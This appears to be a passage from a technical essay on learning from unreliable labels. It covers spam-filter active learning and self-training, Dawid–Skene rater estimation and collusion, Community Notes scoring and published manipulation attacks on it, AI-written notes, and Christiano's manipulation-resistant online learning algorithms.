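where p is the message's distance from the boundary between spam and ham, and b is a constant that sets how often the filter asks. With b = 0.1, the filter always asks about a message on the boundary, asks half the time at a distance of 0.1, and asks 4.8% of the time at a distance of 2. Anyone who uses these labels to estimate error rates has to weight them by the inverse of these probabilities, so a vote at a distance of 2 counts 21 times.

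The probability of requesting a label never reaches zero. Under a simpler rule, the filter requests labels only for messages within a fixed distance of the boundary. A filter that starts badly may then be "never in doubt, but never correct" and get no labels at all. Sculley found that the simpler rule can still work well for spam, because linear filters tend to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones.

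Choosing messages for labeling by the filter's uncertainty helps only if someone labels its mistakes before it becomes confident in them. After three weeks, the filter that blocks the invoices gives them a 97.7% chance of being spam, so this rule would seldom select them. Another filter trained on different evidence might classify them differently right away.

### Training on another filter's verdicts

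A filter can sometimes improve without human corrections, even though the labels it trains on contain another filter's mistakes. Cormack and Mojdeh trained a personal filter using only a global filter's verdicts as labels. They compared how much spam the two filters missed, with the personal filter's threshold set so that both blocked the same share of ham.

The first test used 123,100 messages from the 2008 spam-filtering contest, and the other two used 266,424 messages sent to one person. The table shows the share of spam each filter missed. The last row shows the result for a logistic regression filter that selected about 1% of the messages for a person to label.

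| | Desktop filter | Webmail filter | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ham blocked | 0.63% | 4.24% | 0.25% |
| Global filter alone | 6.64% | 0.81% | 16.70% |
| Naive Bayes, trained on its verdicts | 0.29% | 0.14% | 18.86% |
| Compression model, trained on its verdicts | 3.07% | 0.07% | 23.20% |
| Logistic regression, trained on its verdicts | 5.98% | 1.03% | 31.36% |
| Best combination of global and personal filter | 0.25% | 0.05% | 9.13% |
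| Logistic regression, trained on human labels | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.65% |

The desktop filter missed 22 times as much spam as the best personal filter, and the webmail filter missed 11 times as much. No personal filter beat SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, on its own, but adding a personal filter's scores to SpamAssassin's did. The size of these gains depends partly on the thresholds, which the researchers could match exactly only because they knew the right labels.

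As with human label noise, the effect of a filter's wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern that a personal filter can learn. The desktop filter identified spam by comparing it with messages that other people had reported, so it missed spam that nobody had reported yet. These misses had little to do with the words in a message. A personal filter that used the words was trained on many similar messages with the right label, so the few wrong labels acted like random noise. SpamAssassin relies heavily on patterns in the text, which a personal filter can learn along with the mistakes they cause.

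The personal filter's method matters for the same reason. Logistic regression uses whatever best separates the two sets of labels, including signs of the global filter's errors. For example, if the global filter wrongly blocks a server, the personal filter can learn to block it too, because the server's address appears in the message header. Naive Bayes and the compression model describe spam and ham separately, so they are less likely to pick up such signs.

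Self-training therefore helps when the first filter's errors are scattered among correct labels for similar mail and the second filter either uses different evidence or is too simple to learn the pattern of the errors. It reinforces errors when a whole kind of mail is mislabeled, as with the blocked invoices, or when a filter trains on its own labels. In these tests, the global filter never learned from the personal one, so errors could not build up in a loop between them.

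Human labels still worked far better. In the contest data, the logistic regression filter selected at most 1,000 messages for labelling and missed 0.04% of the spam, about a seventh as much as the best filter trained only on the desktop filter's verdicts. Those labels were simulated and always correct. For the other two tests, the recipient labelled 3,843 messages that the filter had put in a separate folder because it could not classify them confidently.

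## Community Notes and the estimation of rater reliability

In those tests, the human labels were always correct or came from a single recipient. A service that collects labels from many people gets some from careless or dishonest raters, and it rarely has correct answers to check them against. But if several raters label the same items, the service can estimate each rater's accuracy from how often the raters agree, and give more weight to the more accurate ones.

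### Estimating accuracy without right answers

The standard method for estimating rater reliability comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, where many entries may be wrong and often nobody can find out the true values.

The method estimates the right labels and each rater's accuracy together, because each can be estimated from the other. It starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and counts how often each rater agreed with it. It then uses those accuracy estimates to work out how likely each label is to be right, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

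*SkillAggregation* (2024) spells out both steps for two classes, with one accuracy per rater for each class. We use a simpler version in which rater k has a single accuracy pₖ, and spam and ham are equally likely beforehand. The odds that a message is spam are then the product of

- pₖ / (1 − pₖ) for every rater who calls it spam
- (1 − pₖ) / pₖ for every rater who calls it ham.

A rater's new accuracy is the average probability, over all the messages, that the rater's label is right.

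Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara label ten messages. They all agree on five. Ann disagrees with the other two on one message, Ben on two, and Cara on two. Measured against the majority vote, Ann is 90% accurate and the others are 80% accurate. On the message where Ann disagrees with the others, the odds in favour of Ben and Cara are (0.8/0.2)² × (0.1/0.9), or 16 to 9, so Ann has a 36% chance of being right. The next update counts this message as 0.36 of a correct label for Ann and 0.64 of one for each of the others.

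| Updates | Ann's accuracy | Ben's and Cara's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 76.1% | 45% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 74.9% | 49% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 74.4% | 52% |
| Limit | 94.7% | 72.4% | 72% |

After three updates, the method chooses Ann's answer over the majority's. She agrees with Ben on seven messages and with Cara on seven, while Ben and Cara agree with each other on only six. If raters err independently, the one who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Each rater's vote is weighted by the logarithm of pₖ/(1 − pₖ). In the end, Ann's vote has three times the weight of Ben's or Cara's, so it outweighs their two votes combined.

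*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, meaning estimates that no small change would improve. The result can therefore depend on the starting point. For example, the estimates would fit the ten messages above equally well if we reversed every verdict and assumed that Ann is right only 5.3% of the time. Starting from the majority vote avoids this solution, provided the majority is usually right.

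### When raters collude

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) explains that the model assumes raters work independently. The model therefore treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose Ann labels all ten messages correctly, while Ben and Cara are two accounts run by one spammer. Both accounts label the spammer's own four messages as ham and the other six correctly. Measured against the majority vote, the two accounts are 100% accurate and Ann is 60% accurate. Further updates don't change these estimates, because a rater with an estimated accuracy of 100% has infinite weight.

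Colluders don't need a majority to distort the reliability estimates. Suppose two colluders lie about the same 40% of messages, and three honest raters are each right 70% of the time. When the colluders lie, the majority vote is right only if all three honest raters are, which happens 34% of the time. Measured against the majority vote on all messages, the colluders appear to be 85% accurate and the honest raters 69%, although the true figures are 60% and 70%. With weights based on these estimates, the two colluders outvote the three honest raters even when all three oppose them, so after a single update the method does worse than the majority vote it started from.

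*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) tested several methods on a pool of 40 ordinary raters and 5 experts, to which the researchers added up to 40 saboteurs. A maximum likelihood method kept its accuracy until about 35% of the pool were saboteurs. Weighted majority voting did worst, and became less accurate than an unweighted vote when saboteurs made up around 30% of the pool. The better methods' results also varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew.

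A service can test raters on items with known answers, but colluders can answer those honestly and lie only about the items they care about. Dekel and Shamir avoid having several people label each item, since that shrinks the training set. They cap each rater's influence, but their method still requires that most of the data come from good raters.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of the social network X, formerly Twitter, add context to misleading posts. One contributor writes a note, typically a sentence or two with links to sources, and others rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The system began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and an early version used a simple majority threshold. It now selects notes based on agreement between people who usually disagree. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from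 different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model behind this. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes. A rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the system predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. A rater tends to prefer notes whose viewpoint has the same sign as the rater's own. The system infers all of these from the ratings alone, by minimising

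Σ [(r − r̂)² + λᵢ(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + λ_f(fᵤ² + fₙ²)].

The model receives no labels for the viewpoints, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones. The basic rule for showing a note requires iₙ to exceed 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that fₙ must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and gives the penalties as λᵢ = 0.15 and λ_f = 0.03. The penalty on iₙ is therefore five times the penalty on an fₙ of the same size, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.

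Consider two notes with 70 ratings each, about the average, all "helpful". Note A's raters all have viewpoint 0.5, while Note B's are split evenly between 0.5 and −0.5. We hold the raters' terms fixed and set μ and iᵤ to 0.17 each, close to the averages on X. The note's terms must then account for the remaining 1 − 0.34 = 0.66.

For note B, any viewpoint would improve the prediction for one camp and worsen it equally for the other. The best fit has fₙ = 0 and

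iₙ = 0.66 / 1.15 ≈ 0.57,

so X shows the note. For note A, the system minimises

(0.66 − iₙ − 0.5fₙ)² + 0.15iₙ² + 0.03fₙ²,

which gives iₙ ≈ 0.28 and fₙ ≈ 0.69. The viewpoint term absorbs more than half of the support, and note A stays hidden.

More votes from the same camp would raise iₙ only slightly. X scales the penalties to the average number of ratings per note, so they matter less for a note with many ratings, but even with unlimited votes iₙ would approach only 0.29. A camp with a milder viewpoint of 0.3 could raise its note's iₙ to 0.41. That note would still fail because its fₙ would be 0.62, and because X requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero.

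If both camps cast the same number of ratings, a note in this example needs an average rating above 0.8. If every rater in one camp finds the note helpful and nobody chooses "somewhat helpful", more than 60% of raters in the other camp must also find it helpful.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. X showed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Contributors had written a critical note on 25.4% of the posts judged inaccurate, and X showed a note on 27.5% of the posts that had one. For posts judged accurate, the figures were 10.0% and 15.5%. Writers and raters thus both favoured notes on posts that Grok judged inaccurate, although Grok's verdicts can be wrong. Evidence on the accuracy of the notes themselves is older and narrower. *Community-Driven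 API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate.

Most notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and 88.1% still needed more ratings. According to Truong and colleagues, the share rated helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Some notes disappear after X has shown them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that this is especially common on topics such as health and politics, and that showing a note can polarise later ratings.

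Notes are also slow. In a sample of about 30,000 health notes, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours between a post and its first note, and another 7.2 hours before a note received a verdict. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) puts the average time to publication at 15 hours, by which point a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Truong and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for 2021 to early 2025. The delay matters because notes reduce reposting once they appear; Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. According to a comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, public criticism of the delay led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025.

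### Accurate notes that divide raters

The low share of visible notes results partly from the rule. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) objects that requiring agreement can suppress fact-checks of politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear. In the example above, an accurate note that one camp unanimously approves and 40% of the other finds helpful would stay hidden. The model has no term for truth, so if one side rejects a correct note because it dislikes the conclusion, the ratings look the same as if the note were biased.

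One defence of the rule is that raters on both sides of the political divide do respond to the quality of a post. *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes on more misleading posts tended to get higher helpfulness scores and to be less polarised, while political content was associated with lower scores and more polarisation. Lowering the threshold would also weaken the protection against one-sided notes. With a threshold of 0.27 instead of 0.40, note A would pass on its score, and only the additional rules would stop it.

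This answers the criticism that the system ignores accuracy, but it doesn't help a reader who sees a false political claim without a note. In a study that Truong and colleagues cite, 74% of the misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note never displayed it. A hidden note also doesn't mean raters have found the post accurate, since most hidden notes have no verdict.

### Raters who block notes

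Because a note needs broad support, it is easier to block than to get approved. Suppose 90% of honest raters on both sides find a note helpful, so its average rating is 0.9. If one rating in nine comes from saboteurs who are spread evenly across viewpoints and all vote "not helpful", the average falls to 0.8, and the note no longer passes.

Truong and colleagues studied such attacks by simulation, since nobody knows the true helpfulness of real notes or the motives of real raters. They generated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, each with known helpfulness, leniency and viewpoint, and drew about 1.84 million ratings patterned on X's data. Then they ran X's published code on them.

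When each of 2,000 raters rated each of 2,000 notes, the code hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse and uneven as those on X, it hid 30–40% of them even without saboteurs or polarisation, and over 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the notes it published were not helpful enough to be published.

The researchers then made some raters vote against every note that was good enough to publish. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the code hid every helpful note. X tries to catch such raters with a filter that removes anyone whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. Above that 12% share, however, these raters influence the verdicts enough to pass the filter. The filter fails for the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method fails against colluders.

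Saboteurs who targeted only notes with one political slant had to make up about 20% of raters to hide all of those notes, which they did without affecting the others. When raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from one side, saboteurs making up as little as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the target notes.

These percentages apply to attacks on the whole system. The dataset that the simulation imitates has about 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be roughly 138,000 accounts. The simulated saboteurs also recognise helpful notes without error. But a group that wants to hide one note needs a large share of only that note's ratings, and the average note has about 70.

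### Raters who feign a viewpoint

To get a bad note shown, an attacker has to fake agreement between the two sides, and Selvam and colleagues show how this can be done. The system infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an account can appear to hold any viewpoint by rating other notes as a person with that viewpoint would. When the attacker's accounts on both sides then rate the same note as helpful, the system treats their ratings as agreement between the two sides.

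X publishes its ratings after a 48-hour delay, but an attacker may want to rate notes newer than that. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network to predict a note's helpfulness and viewpoint from its text. They put these predictions into the rating formula and had each account choose the rating closest to the result. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up with viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

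The researchers calculated how many extra ratings would lift a recent note above the threshold. Among notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten were enough for 7.0% if the accounts' viewpoints stayed within the range achieved in the simulation, and for 10.7% if they could range from −1 to 1. Among all notes below the threshold, the shares were 27% and 32%, but no note with a score below −0.05 could pass this way. Ten ratings would cost about $30.50, at $3 a month for each account's phone plan and five cents of labour per vote.

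The analysis also found a flaw in the formula that can let a "not helpful" vote raise a note's score. With the raters' terms fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The line's slope is fₙ, and its height at viewpoint zero determines iₙ. Suppose everyone who rated a note has a viewpoint near −0.5 and gave it a 1. If an account at −1 then gives it a 0, a line through both points rises to 2 at viewpoint zero. The penalties reduce this effect but don't eliminate it.

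These results cover only the core model. X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Attackers who reuse their accounts to save money are easier to catch. A note that becomes visible also attracts new ratings, which may cause it to be hidden again.

In response to the attack, X added another check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost from about $30 to $3,000. That estimate comes from the researchers' cost model, not from tests against real attackers, and a company or government could still afford $3,000. Requiring more ratings or stricter identity checks would raise the cost further, but would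 also slow the system down or exclude honest contributors.

### Notes written by AI

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers on these terms in September 2025.

Li and Bakker built an AI note writer and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but the comparison was unfair to the AI. The AI notes usually arrived later, because X offered a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it. The AI notes also received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and the penalty in the scoring formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

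To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. In individual ratings, left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that X's own AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, only AI had proposed a note.

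This growth eases the shortage of notes, but raters' judgments now also influence which notes are written and kept. X trains the AI writer on notes that people have found helpful. Before the writer starts on a post, another model predicts whether the post is likely to get a visible note. This model discards 83% of posts in the largest pool, including about a quarter of those on which a human note succeeded. The writer also deletes its own notes if they seem unlikely to succeed, after as few as three ratings. X lets AI writers submit up to 500 notes a day if they have a high success rate, but only 50 if their rate is 10%.

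All of this saves raters time, but it also rewards AI writers for avoiding accurate notes that one side will reject, so fewer such notes may reach raters. Human contributors can still write notes on any post, and no AI had proposed a note on 30% of the posts with a visible one.

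## Online learning with guarantees against dishonest users

Community Notes and the method of Dawid and Skene both judge raters by how well they agree with other people, so a large enough group of colluders can take over the result. Christiano's dissertation, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), avoids this problem with algorithms that make each decision for one particular user, rather than looking for one verdict that suits everybody. It proves limits on how much dishonest users can harm honest ones, even if the dishonest users are in the majority, know exactly how the algorithm works and coordinate their reports. Online services usually look for suspicious signs instead, such as a new account or odd wording in a review, but attackers can learn to avoid those.

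### Counting only honest users' losses

In each round, the service knows which user it is serving. It picks one of several rules, such as spam filters or ways to choose a merchant, and applies it. The user then reports a loss between −1 (very good) and 1 (very bad). In the basic version, the report shows how every rule would have done, just as a label on an email shows which filters would have been right.

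The obvious aim is to keep the total reported loss low. Christiano's objection is that a merchant can pay dishonest users for good reviews. Suppose a marketplace has 900 honest users and 100 paid ones, and each buys once. Honest users have a loss of 0.2 with an honest merchant and 0.3 with the merchant who buys reviews. The paid users report 1 for the honest merchant and −1 for the one who pays them. The total reported losses are

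- honest merchant: 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 1 = 280
- merchant who buys reviews: 900 × 0.3 − 100 × 1 = 170.

A learner that minimises this total recommends the merchant who buys reviews. It has no regret by the ordinary measure, but the honest users are worse off by 90.

Christiano therefore counts only the rounds that serve a user in the honest group H. If uₜ is the user in round t, rₜ is the rule the service picks, and ℓₜ(r) is the reported loss of rule r, then

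regret(H) = Σ ℓₜ(rₜ) − minᵣ Σ ℓₜ(r),

where both sums run over the rounds in which uₜ belongs to H.

H can be any group whose members report honestly and would all do well with the same rule. The bound holds for every such group at the same time, so the algorithm doesn't need a list of H's members as input.

### Rules that learn when to sleep

If a rule gave no advice to dishonest users, their reports would not affect its rating. Learning theorists call rules that only sometimes give advice "sleeping experts". They have standard methods for combining such rules, but the hard part is deciding when each one should give advice.

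One solution, which is impractical with many users, is to copy each rule for every possible group of users and keep each copy active only for its group. The copy for the true H would then do well. This wouldn't take much more data, because regret depends on the logarithm of the number of copies. But 300 users can form 2³⁰⁰ groups, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no computer could store nearly that many copies.

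Christiano has each rule learn whom to advise instead. The simplest version of the algorithm comes from his earlier paper *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016). Every rule has an overall weight and, for each user, a separate chance of being awake. A round then works as follows:

1. The service identifies the user and looks up each rule's chance of being awake for that user.
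2. It picks a rule with probability proportional to the rule's weight times its chance of being awake.
3. After the user's report, it calculates the average loss of the rules, using the same probabilities.
4. A rule that did better than this average gains weight, and a rule that did worse loses weight. The change is proportional to the rule's chance of being awake, so a sleeping rule keeps its weight.
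5. If the rule did better than average, its chance of being awake for this user rises. If it did worse, the chance falls.

Suppose there are two rules, a good one that recommends the honest merchant and a bad one that recommends the merchant who buys reviews. One paid account keeps reporting a loss of 1 for the good rule and −1 for the bad one. The table shows the effect with a learning rate of one half, which is high but makes the pattern easy to see.

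| False reports | Good rule's weight if it can't sleep | Good rule's weight if it can | Chance it is awake for this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 6% | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 22% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.002% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Many | 0% | 21% | 0% |

Once the good rule is inactive for the paid account, further reports from that account no longer lower the rule's weight. The bad rule's weight also stops rising, because it is the only rule active for this account and its loss therefore equals the average. The paid account keeps getting recommendations for the merchant it praises, which doesn't hurt anyone else. A second paid account could lower the good rule's weight again, so the damage depends on the number of paid accounts rather than the number of reports.

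The proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose the honest users do much worse than they would have with the best rule for them. That rule could then gain a lot of weight by staying awake only for honest users, and because it learns when to sleep, it gains nearly that much. But no rule's weight can exceed 1, so no rule can keep beating the average while awake. The honest users' regret therefore can't be large.

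Users can reduce a good rule's weight even when their reports seem indifferent to it. Suppose the rule is awake for an account whose reports put it 1 above the average half the time and 1 below it the other half. With a learning rate of 0.1, each pair of reports multiplies the rule's weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so 1,000 reports leave it with less than 1% of its original weight. The full algorithm prevents this by adding the expected shrinkage to the losses it uses to learn when the rule should sleep.

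### What dishonest users can cost

The honest users pay for finding the best rule and for finding out whom to ignore. In the dissertation, one version of the algorithm starts with every rule awake for every user, so the rules only have to learn about the dishonest ones. With N users, of whom a share α is dishonest, M rules and T decisions in all, the honest users' total regret is then at most about

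√(T(αN + log M)).

If each user makes k decisions, T equals kN. Dividing by N gives an average per user of

√(k(α + (log M)/N)).

In a service with millions of users, (log M)/N is tiny, which leaves roughly √(kα). The values in the table omit a constant factor, so they are more useful for comparison than as predictions.

| Decisions per user (k) | 0.1% dishonest | 1% dishonest | 10% dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
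| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

If 10% of users are dishonest, the extra regret per decision is 0.32 for a user who makes one decision and 0.01 for a user who makes 1,000. Christiano acknowledges that the bound offers little protection until users have made at least a few decisions.

This is compatible with Kearns and Li's limit on learning from corrupted examples, because their learner has to find one rule for everybody and can't tell who supplied which example. In Christiano's model, every report is linked to the user who made it, so the learner can eventually find out which rules work for an honest user from that user's own reports.

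Pooling data still helps, even with many dishonest users. Suppose 10,000 users each make 100 decisions, choosing among 1,000 rules, and again leave out constants. A user who learns alone has a regret of about √(100 × 6.9) ≈ 26, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. If 10% of the users are dishonest, pooling reduces this to 3.2. If the honest users could identify each other from the start, it would be 0.3, so nearly all of the remaining regret comes from not knowing whom to trust.

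When most users are dishonest, the 2016 paper has a better bound. If a fraction β of users are honest and they make a fraction β of the decisions, the regret per honest user is about √(k(log(1/β) + (log M)/(βN))). In the same example with 10% honest users, the regret is 15, still well below 26. If only one user in 1,000 is honest, pooling no longer helps.

The √(kα) bound also assumes that dishonest users are no more active than honest ones. T includes their decisions, so if they make 90% of all decisions, the bound is about three times as high as it would be without those decisions. Another version in the dissertation counts only the honest users' decisions, but replaces α with

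α log(1/α) + (1 − α) log(1/(1 − α)).

With 10% dishonest users this is 0.33 instead of 0.1, which raises the bound by a factor of 1.8.

### Using friendships

The algorithms so far treat each user separately, which wastes information if the service knows who is friends with whom, because honest people's friends are usually honest too. To use this information, the algorithm has to consider how users group together, and the number of possible groupings again grows exponentially.

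Christiano replaces the list of groupings with a matrix X that has a row and a column for every user. The entry Xᵤᵥ is the estimated probability that users u and v belong to the same group. For 1,000 users, the matrix has a million entries.

Finding the best matrix among those that correspond to a real mix of groupings is NP-hard, so the algorithm uses a looser condition, known as a relaxation. It accepts any positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal. Positive semidefinite means that Σ wᵤwᵥXᵤᵥ is never negative, whatever numbers w we give the users. Every real mix meets this condition, but so do some impossible ones. For example, if users A and B are in the same group with probability 0.7, and so are B and C, then A and C must be together at least 40% of the time. The relaxation still accepts a matrix in which A and C are never together, though it would reject that matrix if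 the other two probabilities were 1.

The algorithm can search this larger set efficiently. Because the set includes every real grouping, a learner that does nearly as well as the best matrix also does nearly as well as the best real grouping. For each rule, the algorithm picks the matrix that minimises

past losses + (1/η) [−log det(X + I) − (1/d) Σ Xᵤᵥ],

where η is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix, d is the number of friends each user has, and the sum covers every user u and each of u's friends v. The log-determinant term keeps the matrix from becoming too certain on little evidence, and the sum favours putting friends in the same group. In the full version, each user has separate rows for "honest" and "dishonest", and the "honest" entry gives the rule's chance of being awake for that user.

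The bound then depends on αₑ, the share of honest users' links that lead to dishonest users, instead of α, and αₑ can be much smaller. Christiano compares the fraction of internet users who are malicious with the fraction of one's Facebook friends who are. An attacker can open thousands of accounts and link them to one another, but must get honest users to accept links to raise αₑ. Hijacked accounts are more dangerous because they already have honest friends.

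In the dissertation's introduction the new bound is √(kαₑ), which would be meaningful even for a single decision. The full theorem adds a term that depends on the number of friends, which makes the regret per user about

√(k(αₑ + (log d)/d)).

If one link in 1,000 leads to a dishonest user, √αₑ is 0.03. The full expression for one decision is then 0.22 with 100 friends per user and 0.09 with 1,000. Without the social graph, it was 0.32 when 10% of users were dishonest. The improvement for new users is therefore modest unless people have very many friends. Some term of this kind is unavoidable, because if the users form separate clusters of friends and only one person in each cluster ever makes decisions, the algorithm can learn nothing from the friendships.

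### When users see only one outcome

A review of one merchant doesn't show how another would have done. Christiano extends his method to this case, but with S merchants the bound becomes useful only when each user makes more than S decisions. S is only 2 when the choice is between the inbox and the spam folder. In a marketplace with 500 merchants, each user would have to buy more than 500 times, and could try every merchant without anyone's help in that many purchases.

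He proves that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. In his proof, a separate coin flip determines how each user's first transaction with each merchant would go, so one user's experience doesn't help predict another's.

Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2005), in *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, had obtained a much stronger result by making stronger assumptions. In their model, a constant share of users is honest, and these users form coalitions whose members can expect the same quality when they try the same product at the same time. The average regret per honest user then falls to any chosen small constant in polylogarithmic time, so the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Earlier methods needed time proportional to the size itself, according to the abstract of a talk on this work with the same title.

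Their model lets quality change over time, so it covers an eBay seller who delivers reliably for a year and then stops. But it assumes that quality is equal for all buyers at any given time, which excludes a seller who serves well-known reviewers promptly and cheats everyone else in the same week. Christiano thinks this assumption will probably fail if some of the sellers are dishonest too.

A marketplace can also address the easier problem of deciding whether a user should deal with one particular merchant or other user. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives an algorithm that at first approves every interaction. It then learns adjustments that approve more interactions within a group or fewer between that group and outsiders. The goal is a state where no such adjustment would help much, so that every honest group does nearly as well as if its members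 had dealt only with each other.

Christiano's example is a community whose members do each other favours that often fail by chance. If Bob says he got no benefit from Alice's favour, nobody can tell whether she tried and failed, she only claimed to have tried, or he is lying. The algorithm only has to learn which interactions are beneficial over time, so it doesn't need to find out which of these happened. Over k interactions per user, each dishonest user causes the honest ones a total loss of at most about k^(2/3), which is 100 for k = 1,000. Christiano also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below about √k, or 32.

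### Choosing from a short list

In Christiano's model, the learner finds out which rules work for honest users from their repeated reports. A learner that gets all its data at once, with no record of who supplied it, cannot test rules this way. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what such a learner can still learn when most of the data may be false.

In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. For example, if half of the data is genuine and the other half is an identical copy shifted by a large amount, nobody can tell which half is real, but the learner can still return two answers, one of which is right.

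Suppose 100 people report how long a seller takes to deliver, and only 30 of them are honest. The honest reports are all close to 12 days, while 35 false ones say 2 days and another 35 say 4 days. The average, 5.7 days, is far from the truth, but a list of three estimates, 2, 4 and 12 days, contains the right answer. The list can be short because 100 reports can contain at most three separate groups of 30 or more. False reports close to the honest ones can't move that group's estimate far, and those further away form a separate group.

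The learner needs a little trusted data to choose from the list, which the marketplace in this example could get by placing one order itself. Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model, and estimate that the number of trusted examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list.

The reverse also works. Suppose three trusted examples would be enough to learn from, but the learner has none, and a tenth of its data is genuine. Three examples picked at random will all be genuine about once in 1,000 draws. If the learner draws 3,000 sets of three and computes an answer from each, there is a 95% chance that at least one answer comes from genuine data alone.

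The method's weakness is accuracy. When a share β of the data is genuine, Charikar and colleagues' bound on the error in estimating an average grows roughly as σ/√β, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data. At 10% genuine data, the bound is about three times the spread. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that trusted data can't fix this, since even the best answer on an inaccurate list is inaccurate, and studies how to make the list more accurate. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the semi-verified model to crowd workers' labels to learn rules that compare a score with a threshold.

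### What the guarantees assume

Christiano's dissertation gives proofs but no experiments on real users. Some of its algorithms would also be slow. The one that decides which interactions to approve solves a matrix problem for every decision, which takes more than quadratic time in the number of users, or over a trillion steps for a million users. Christiano leaves open whether a faster method, perhaps one that spreads the work among the users, could give similar guarantees.

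The guarantees also require lasting identities, and the 2014 paper assumes that users can verify who is who. A spammer who opens a new account for every few reports can do more damage with each one. Christiano suggests charging new accounts an entry fee and sharing the money among users to compensate them for the harm, but he leaves the design as an open problem. Another open problem is how to reuse what the algorithm learns about a user, so that a service that handles both email and product reviews could identify dishonest users once instead of twice.

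Honest users also have to share interests, since the benchmark is the best single rule for all of H. If they don't, the bound can still apply to smaller groups. The 2016 paper shows that when users fall into m groups with different tastes, each user's regret from finding the right group is roughly √(k log m) over k decisions, provided each group has many users. For the newsletter that 60% of recipients want and 40% consider spam, m is 2, and the regret over 100 decisions is about 8, compared with 26 for a user who learns alone among 1,000 rules.

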